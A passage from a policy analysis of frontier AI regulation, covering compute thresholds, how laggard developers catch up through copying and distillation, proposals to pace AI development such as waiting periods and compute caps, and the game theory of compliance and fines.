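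Kumar and Manning projected the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of the training compute. As total compute grows, models in this group will pass any fixed compute threshold.

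The forecast counts models, so a company that releases five models is counted five times. It includes models that developers offer only in China, where neither EU nor American law would apply, and may include image and video generators that are outside the EU rules. But it leaves out companies that come under the rules by modifying a model, and its data miss many lesser-known models. The number of regulated models could therefore be higher or lower than the forecast.

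Even the low end of the forecast, 45 models above 10^26 FLOP, is too many for the threshold to single out a leader. In California and New York, the revenue test would then do more to determine which developers have the heavier duties, and it measures a company's size rather than the capability of its models.

### How quickly the required compute falls

The threefold yearly fall in the example is a round number. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why training gets cheaper: better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Better chips make it cheaper to cross a threshold measured in FLOP, so more companies do, while better algorithms let a company match an older model without crossing it.

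Estimates of algorithmic progress usually give how long the required compute takes to halve. Pilz and colleagues cite nine months for image classifiers and an early estimate of 10 to 25 months for language models. The finished study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found about eight months.

| Halving time | Fall per year | Time for the requirement to fall from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 |
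|---|---|---|
| 25 months | 1.4-fold | 40 months |
| 10 months | 2.3-fold | 16 months |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 14 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 13 months |

At the eight-month rate, the laggard in the example reaches the duty's threshold after 13 months instead of 12. More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If training compute fell that fast, the interval would be five months. But the estimate is for the cost of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper, so it is an uncertain guide to how fast training compute falls.

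### How far behind laggards are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a convenient measure of the gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that the leaders have not released, so the leaders may be further ahead than it shows.

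These gaps are short compared with the 13 months in the table. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a laggard matching a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 2.3 × 10^26 after three months and about 1.6 × 10^26 after seven. General progress in algorithms would therefore leave a close rival above the American threshold. To fall below it, a laggard would have to be further behind or save compute by learning from the leader.

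### What a laggard saves by following

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies can compensate for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. A gap of that size was realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

Such a company could try to invent better methods than the leader. Epoch AI doubts that this favours laggards, because testing new methods takes a lot of compute and the richest companies can hire the best researchers.

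Copying is more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. One of these was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. If these figures are right, o1 was above the EU's threshold and R1 was below it, although R1 came close to OpenAI's performance on some benchmarks.

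Spillovers can also help leaders, who can copy others' work too, especially from open models. A laggard that learns a new method on the day of its release still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead.

Distillation gives laggards the clearest advantage. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it cuts the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities several-fold, and by much more for narrow ones. The savings are limited because small models retain less of the original model's ability. On AIME, a mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, while two models trained on its outputs scored 72.6% (32 billion parameters) and 28.9% (1.5 billion). Epoch AI concludes that laggards can narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably not close it.

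A laggard can thus reach a capability below the line that the leader first reached above it.

A company that follows the leader should also spend less on experiments. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only 9.6% of that went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went to things like trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that knows from the leader what works could skip much of this, so final runs should make up a larger share of its compute spending.

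Denain and Wu could test this on two followers, because MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For every $10 million spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $94 million on other research compute, Z.ai $71 million and MiniMax $34 million. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's split is much like OpenAI's. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, although that calculation understates the share. With only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

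### The case for a compute line

Belfield mainly argues that a compute threshold affects very few companies. Only five to ten can afford frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year. Compliance costs are a small fraction of what they already spend. The threshold also exempts nearly all small firms.

Before training starts, a company also knows roughly how much compute it will use. It may discover a dangerous capability only after training or even after release, when someone may already have misused or stolen the model. A compute threshold lets a regulator ask for precautions in advance.

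Pilz and colleagues add that the biggest spenders will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. In their model, better algorithms and chips let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and let every developer get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). As long as performance has no ceiling, the biggest spenders stay ahead. If the worst risks come from the most capable models, a regulator with limited staff should start with these companies.

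Current American requirements also delay the leader very little. Under the RAISE Act, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model, so the leader does not have to wait while its rivals catch up. Astral Codex Ten's cost estimate for such rules implied that they would shorten the American lead by only a few days.

Whether a threshold punishes the leader depends more on the duties attached to it than on the number, so the same threshold could matter much more if lawmakers made those duties heavier. In the earlier example, a four-month review that exempted the laggard cut a six-month lead to two months. The EU's power to restrict access and the Senate draft's power to block models could cause similar delays.

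### Equal danger with fewer duties

The access effect is also the main argument against a compute threshold. If a frontier model can help someone design a biological weapon, so can a laggard's equally capable model, even if it took less compute to train. The leader would have to assess and report the risk, while the laggard might have no duties.

Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread and want governments to use the time before they do. Leading developers would warn the government about what they find and could use their stronger models for defence, for example by repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A compute threshold would then be a source of early warning. Early warning helps less where attack is much easier than defence, as may be true in biotechnology. For such capabilities, they say, governments may have to restrict the spread altogether.

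The open-weight figures suggest that the warning may come only a few months ahead. A rule that covers only the leader would have to produce a usable defence in that time, because nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has published them.

Caputo also objects that most thresholds date from when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Reasoning models also gain ability from later training and from extra computation while they answer a question. California and New York address part of this problem by counting later training, but they do not count the computation used to answer. Two models with equal training compute therefore have the same legal status, even if one becomes far more capable when it uses more computation per answer.

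### Alternatives to a compute line

A capability test would track danger more directly than a compute threshold. It would cover an efficient laggard once its model became dangerous, and would keep covering it even after the leader had moved on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. This relative threshold, measured in time, would include open-weight developers that are three to seven months behind, however much compute they used, whereas the relative compute threshold in the example never covered a laggard one year behind.

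However, capability tests come late and depend on the developer's honest effort. Heavy duties give a developer a reason not to find a dangerous capability, as Anthropic's old policy did, so someone outside the company would have to run or check the tests. Testing every developer would also impose a fixed cost on firms whose models are far from dangerous.

A spending test is easier to apply than a compute threshold. New York's original $100 million threshold was based on training costs, while the present one is based on revenue. A test based on spending on all research compute would include the experiments that a training threshold ignores. OpenAI spent $5 billion on such compute in 2024, compared with $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai over slightly later twelve-month periods, so a $1 billion threshold would cover OpenAI and exempt the other two. But it would also exempt any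 laggard that stays below the threshold by learning from the leader, so it would favour fast followers at least as much as a compute threshold does.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the developer as a whole. They argue that tests of released models would miss other sources of harm, such as weak security, poor decisions by managers and models used only inside the company. All frontier developers would have at least a basic audit, and those closest to the state of the art would soon have a deeper one. A laggard would have lighter duties than the leader but would not be exempt. Much of an audit's cost is probably fixed, though, so it would burden a small developer near the frontier more than a large one.

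Regulators can combine these tests, using a compute threshold to decide which models need a capability test and the result of that test to decide which duties apply. The EU's presumption already resembles this arrangement. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to plan for changing what a threshold measures as well as where it is set.

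In the example, the compute needed to match the leader's present model falls from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. A regulator that wanted to screen every model with that capability would have to lower its threshold by two thirds each year, whereas one that wanted to cover only the frontier would have to raise it fourfold each year.

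## Proposals to slow frontier AI development

Current rules based on compute thresholds mostly require reporting and barely delay the leader. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits that would slow their companies down. This counts against the claim that safety rules punish leaders, unless the leaders expect the limits to slow their rivals at least as much.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would have to comply |
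|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, for the first 60 to 90 days | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Amodei's capability gates | Training or using models above set capability levels without matching safety measures | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Anthropic's own wait | The same research use as in Amodei's proposal, for 14 days | Anthropic alone |
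| AI Futures Project's compute rules | The share of computing power that goes to making models more capable | American frontier companies |
| AI Futures Project's age rule | Using models less than nine months old for AI research | American frontier companies |
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | How far AI may exceed human ability without proven safeguards | Companies that agree to them |

### What the companies asked for

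In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees have. Limits on the pace of progress would come later and would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, then cooperation with China. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.

The November essay outlined a federal law that, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The law would impose a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. An agency could extend this period well beyond 90 days. The law would also set capability gates, which would stop a company from training or using a model above a certain level until its safety and security had improved to match.

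Anthropic began with a 14-day wait during which safety and security research can continue. It also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Parekh, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

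OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a shared limit on capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would agree on a level that no model may pass until its developer shows adequate safeguards, and would then move to a higher level. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that always gave the correct next word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

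Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a perplexity limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction. The limit would therefore burden a company that improves its models through better prediction more than a rival that relies on reinforcement learning.

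A capability limit stops the leader first. A leader might reach the limit three months before a laggard and need six months to prove that its safeguards work. If the laggard reused the leader's evidence and finished in three months, both would pass the limit on the same day.

IFP, a technology policy think tank, proposes a slowdown only if automated AI research passes a threshold of serious risk. Policy would then encourage companies to move resources to other uses, such as serving customers and developing applications. This too would affect the leader first if the threshold depended on what each company's own models could do.

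### A 90-day wait and a three-month lead

Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), but the phrase doesn't specify which model is the baseline. If it is the developer's own previous model, a laggard also has to wait with each major new model, but if it is the best model in the industry, a laggard that merely catches up does not. Anthropic's own promise points to the industry's best, since it covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

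Suppose the leader finishes a model on day 0 and the laggard finishes an equally capable one on day 90.

| Rule | Leader may use its model for research | Laggard may use its equal | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | day 0 | day 90 | 90 days |
| 90 days for both | day 90 | day 180 | 90 days |
| 90 days, laggard exempt | day 90 | day 90 | none |
| 60 days, laggard exempt | day 60 | day 90 | 30 days |
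| 14 days, laggard exempt | day 14 | day 90 | 76 days |

The exemption removes the leader's head start in research, but not its whole lead. The leader may still be able to sell the new model, and it can continue its research with the previous model. To see how much the wait delays the next model, suppose that the next model takes 180 days of research with the previous model's help, that the new model makes research 25% faster, and that neither company copies the other.

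| Rule | Leader's next model | Laggard's equal | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | day 144 | day 234 | 90 days |
| 90 days for both | day 162 | day 252 | 90 days |
| 90 days, laggard exempt | day 162 | day 234 | 72 days |

The leader's loss follows from a short formula, as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready:

days lost per model = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 90-day wait to use it sets the leader back 18 days. If the model doubled the pace of research, the wait would set the leader back 45 days, half of its lead. An exemption for laggards therefore matters more as AI does more of the research.

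The loss also recurs with every model. Once the lead has fallen to 72 days, the laggard can use its new model for research 18 days before the leader can use its own equally good one. At that rate, the two companies would be level after five models. If the laggard then moved ahead, its models would advance the frontier and it would have to wait too, so the exemption would not give it a lasting lead.

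*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed rule. It covers a model only if the model is above a minimum level of capability and substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. If "the last one" can be any company's model, a laggard 90 days behind is exempt because the leader's model has just completed its wait, but a laggard 60 days behind is still covered because the leader's model has not. In the example, the lead would fall from 90 days to 72 and then stay there.

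Lawmakers could avoid these problems by comparing each model with the developer's own previous one, or by basing the rules on the model's age. AI Futures Project's rule would bar developers from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. The rule would treat a leader's new model and a laggard's equally capable later model the same way.

Anthropic's promise not to use a new model for its own capability research leaves another gap, because it doesn't cover customers. If a law restricted only the developer's own research, and the leader sold access to its model during the wait, a laggard could use that model for research before the leader could. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules on a developer's internal use from "uniform" rules that also cover use outside the company. Only a uniform rule closes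 this gap, and it requires monitoring what customers do with the model.

### Limits on computing power for research

*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from AI Futures Project, would limit research directly. It suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause.

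*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a later version in which companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. A cap on capability research would follow. In the paper's illustration, one company cuts that research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

A percentage cap preserves the ratio of research compute between companies. If the leader has ten times the laggard's compute and each may use 15% for capability research, the leader still has ten times as much for research. But each company also needs a use for the other 85%. Birch, the large laggard in the earlier example, has most of the customers and could easily use its spare chips to serve them, while Alder, the small leader, might have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

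The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they must devote to safety, so that nobody gains an advantage by labelling capability research as safety research. A company that mislabelled its research would pay for it and share the benefits with its competitors. Competitors would also get genuine safety work for free. Every company would have the same duty, but the one with the most compute would contribute the most.

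### How long the delays would be

Several estimates of the effect on AI progress use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland estimated the delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

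| Measure | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They rest on the generous assumptions that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. As in the example, each wait delays progress by less than its full length, but the delays add up over successive models.

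Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues in the meantime. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would gain about a year.

If every company complied, these delays would change how soon AI reached a milestone but not necessarily who was ahead. If Anthropic alone kept its 14-day wait, Lifland's estimate implies that it would reach the white-collar milestone about four weeks later than it otherwise would. Four weeks is nearly a third of a three-month lead, so a promise that critics consider trivial could matter in a close race.

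### When the leader slows, there is less to copy

AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted America rests on there being less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this effect for a leading country and a follower. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by copying, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less to copy, until the follower has only its own research. With a steady amount of own research, a, and an initial gap, G, the follower catches up after

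ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, and 80% of its progress comes from diffusion. If one unit of capability is a month of the leader's normal progress, G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13. The formula gives twelve months, twice the original lead.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap if copying slows | Gap if the follower keeps its old pace |
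|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | |
| 12 | 0 | |

Most of the protection comes late. A three-month stop reduces the leader's advantage by 2.5 months instead of three. In the earlier example of a four-month review, the leader was four months ahead after twelve months of steady catch-up, but under Gan's equation its lead would be only about three months.

The leader can rebuild the gap after the three-month stop. At full speed it moves faster than the follower, which has less to copy than before. Within six months the gap grows from 3.5 to about 4.9, and it eventually returns to six. If the leader slowed to half speed permanently, the gap would settle at about 2.3. The follower could overtake the leader only if the leader moved more slowly than the follower's own research, which in this example runs at a fifth of the leader's full speed.

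Gan calculated the 80% share from AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time rather than measuring it, so the model cannot confirm those estimates. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion provides 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%. Epoch AI's evidence on distillation supports the mechanism but does not measure its share of a whole country's progress.

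The protection is also weaker against a rival with similar resources. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and relying entirely on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months rather than six because computing power keeps growing. Diffusion may therefore protect American companies from a Chinese follower with less compute, but do little to protect any one of them from an American competitor of similar size.

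### A follower outside the law

Gan's fuller model adds growing compute and a monthly chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe. In the model, the follower ignores the leader's rules and develops AI at full speed. The table gives the total risk under two assumptions about when the danger ends.

| What the leading country does | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
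|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps below a monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Stops for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

If the leader's AI were the only danger, the older-model rule would reduce the risk from 75% to 68%, and the risk limit would reduce it to 65%. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to build equally powerful AI with less safety research. The fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period.

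This conflicts with the advice of AI Futures Project, which prefers to slow development late because the risk is then higher and capable models can help with safety research. Gan's result suggests that late delays work well only if the follower slows down too. Amodei's waiting period most resembles the older-model rule, although a wait of 60 to 90 days would have a smaller effect than a long lag.

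The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The figures in the column where the danger ends early also depend on the assumption that whoever finishes first can protect everyone from the other country's AI.

Supporters of pacing have other answers to the fear that China would gain. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, which can run more artificial researchers and experiments as AI takes over more research. Parrack also considers how this argument could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls might not work, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

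Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside the domestic limits. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better protection of algorithms, lengthens it to 14.9 months. The model leaves out the costs of these measures.

### A pause by both countries

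Lifland doubts that domestic limits can make the risk very small, because doing so would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland thinks it probably requires an international agreement, and would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

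An agreement to pause covers the follower too, but it creates a temptation to cheat. Gan models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI systems while their computing power continues to grow. The visible gap between the systems stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed development would close it faster the longer the pause had lasted. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

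The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to a country when both comply, 3.2 when it cheats without discovery, and 1 when both race. Cheating does not pay if the chance of discovery is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 32%

As the catch-up time falls, countries must monitor more intensively to keep a 32% chance of discovering a violation. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and will not spend more than that on inspections. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. Alternatively, requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and verifying that it does, would make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement to month 25.5.

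Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates do not predict how long a treaty would last. A small lead also makes an agreement harder to start. The follower with equal compute can catch up in 4.4 months, which is below the 6.9-month limit on the first day. A domestic rule that shrank America's lead could therefore make a later agreement with China harder to enforce, unless monitoring became cheaper.

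### Whether the leaders want protection

If every company near the frontier has to wait, the leader keeps its 90-day lead, and a laggard that had hoped to overtake it by working faster faces the same limit. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and Karpf's observation that the company asking for a slowdown is winning are strongest in this case.

The charge is less plausible if the alleged aim is to keep out start-ups, because Amodei's framework applies only at or near the frontier. It is least plausible if the waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, because the rule would then burden only the leader, and raising rivals' costs could not be the motive. The dispute over whom the waiting period would protect therefore depends largely on its wording, which is still unsettled.

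Some of Amodei's other positions are also hard to explain as a search for protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Both would expose Anthropic to further costs, although its rivals would face them too.

Sceptics can reply that Anthropic's voluntary steps have done it little harm so far. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected Anthropic to lose its position. When Anthropic called for a slowdown earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

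Anthropic has a reason besides profit to prefer a rule that makes its rivals wait too. Amodei says its strategy of setting a safer example, the "Race to the Top", "works better if you are the leading company". But according to a footnote in the November essay, the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz uses this concession against Amodei, arguing that a company that can promote safety from second place has less excuse to race for first.

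Capture could also happen after a law passes. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises rules that let a company proceed once it convinces auditors that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decision would depend on contestable judgements. Companies might carry on as before with official approval, and regulators could favour one company over another. Amodei's capability gates have this weakness.

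The AI Futures Project considers compute limits harder to abuse, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company and an auditor can check it. A government could still overlook a violation, but it would find it harder to invent one. Lifland nevertheless supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, arguing that companies cannot weigh the risks of their own work impartially.

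### Too weak, or too easy to evade

Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost absurdly short, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if six more generations of models stood between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous AI, an assumption Häggström calls optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. The time gained would be less than that, because research continues during the waits.

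Amodei rejects halting AI development entirely as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favourably than Häggström does, calling its effect "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the method, but wants a longer wait. Westover suggests a six-month lag as a stopgap.

The longer the wait, the more of its lead the leader loses if the laggard is exempt. In the earlier example, with a 25% speed-up, a six-month wait would set the leader back 36 days per model instead of 18. The 90-day lead would fall to 54 days after one model if the laggard were exempt, but would not change if both had to wait. Westover's version avoids the problem by applying to every model from the previous six months, whether or not it advances the frontier.

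Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that pacing has no agreed definition and warns that lawmakers may adopt one of many flawed mechanisms if nobody develops a better one in time. Companies can often get around limits on inputs by substituting something the rule does not count. For example, a company could generate training data before a compute cap begins, or pay another firm to generate it afterwards. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

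A waiting period has a similar weakness, since a company could secretly run its new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research inputs therefore needs verified accounts of all the company's compute, even if the rule doesn't mention compute.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of their proposal, concede that companies determined to cheat could defeat a basic audit. They think stronger measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could secretly use 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this company would do research about 18% faster than an honest rival under the same cap.

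## Who complies: leaders, laggards and enforcement

A company that secretly exceeds a compute cap gains a speed advantage over a rival that complies. Whether it has a reason to cheat depends on the size of the lead, the delay the rule causes and the penalty the company expects.

### The compliance condition

Suppose complying with a rule delays a developer by d months, the leader is L months ahead, and the first to finish wins a prize worth B, regardless of when they finish. Each developer decides in secret whether to comply or cheat.

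| | Lead longer than the delay (L > d) | Lead shorter than the delay (L < d) |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | Leader wins | Leader wins |
| Only the leader cheats | Leader wins | Leader wins |
| Only the laggard cheats | Leader wins | Laggard wins |
| Both cheat | Leader wins | Leader wins |

If the leader is six months ahead and complying causes a two-month delay, a laggard that cheats still finishes four months after a leader that complies. Neither can change the result by cheating, so even a small penalty makes both comply. If the lead is three months and the delay is four, a laggard that cheats finishes a month before a complying leader and takes the prize. A leader that expects this can keep the prize only by cheating too. The expected penalty (the penalty times the chance of having to pay it) must then exceed B to rule out cheating.

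A penalty somewhat smaller than the prize can work badly, because the laggard may still cheat often. The laggard gains from cheating only if the leader complies, and the leader needs to cheat only if the laggard does. If either always made the same choice, the other could exploit it, so game theory predicts that each will sometimes comply and sometimes cheat. When the expected penalty is a share p of the prize, the leader complies with probability p and the laggard cheats with probability p.

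| Expected penalty as a share of the prize | Leader complies | Laggard complies | Laggard wins | Winner took the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Over 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At 90% compliance, the rule almost always restrains the leader, and a laggard that cheats usually wins. Real companies don't randomise this neatly, but a laggard can still gain more by disobeying when it is more confident that the leader will obey.

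### Uncertain leads, second prizes and small fines

Companies rarely know the exact lead. Suppose the leader and the laggard both think it is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, and complying with the rule takes two months. A cheating laggard would then beat a complying leader a third of the time, so an expected penalty of a third of the prize is enough to deter both companies from cheating. For a four-month delay, the expected penalty must be two thirds of the prize. When the lead is uncertain, the required penalty therefore rises gradually with the delay instead of jumping at L = d. Short delays are somewhat harder to enforce than if the lead were known to be long, and long delays are easier to enforce than if it were known to be short.

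A reward for second place also reduces what a firm can lose by complying. If the winner gets 70% of the prize and the runner-up 30%, the difference between winning and losing is 40% of the prize, and an expected penalty above that amount deters cheating even when the lead is short.

A laggard with few assets is harder to deter with fines because it cannot pay more than it has. If it owns €20 million and the prize is worth €1 billion, a €2 billion fine deters it no more than a €20 million fine. Small device makers can similarly escape part of a large legal claim through bankruptcy. But the €2 billion fine could deter a wealthy leader, which would then comply and lose to the laggard.

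Regulators can also take away the prize by barring the offender's product. This threatens a leader that expects to win, while a laggard that would otherwise get nothing loses nothing by breaking the rules. But if second place is worth 30% of the prize and first place 70%, a laggard that forfeits everything when caught will comply as long as the chance of being caught exceeds 57%.

### What the law can take

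The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and the section that sets this fine includes no penalty for breaking them.

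The table treats a euro and a dollar as equal.

| Yearly revenue | Maximum EU fine | Largest gain the EU fine deters at a 50% chance of paying | SB 53 maximum per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 15 million | 7.5 million | none |
| 1 billion | 30 million | 15 million | 1 million |
| 100 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 million |

Suppose winning is worth €1 billion to each company. The EU fine could deter the largest company but neither of the others. If the largest company led by less than the delay from complying, it would comply and a smaller rival could overtake it by cheating. If a small company led, it could extend its lead by cheating while the largest company complied. A fine based on revenue favours whichever company is smaller, so whether it hurts the leader depends on the leader's size.

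For a large company, a fine of 3% of turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it four months early would bring in 3.3% of a year's revenue, slightly more than the fine, even if being first brought no extra benefit. California's maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, or less than eighteen hours' worth, though a company that commits many violations could owe much more.

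California considered harsher penalties. An earlier bill would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $1 billion of compute, the maximum fine would have been $100 million, then $300 million. This formula would have exposed the developer with the largest training run to the largest fines, and a laggard that reached the same capability with less compute would have risked less. Legislators also lowered the maximum fine in SB 53 itself from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to the California State Assembly.

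These limits leave out other costs of breaking the law, such as lost customers and private lawsuits, which may matter more than the fine to a company with a valuable reputation. In most cases, current laws barely delay a company, so a small penalty may be enough to deter violations.

### The chance of getting caught

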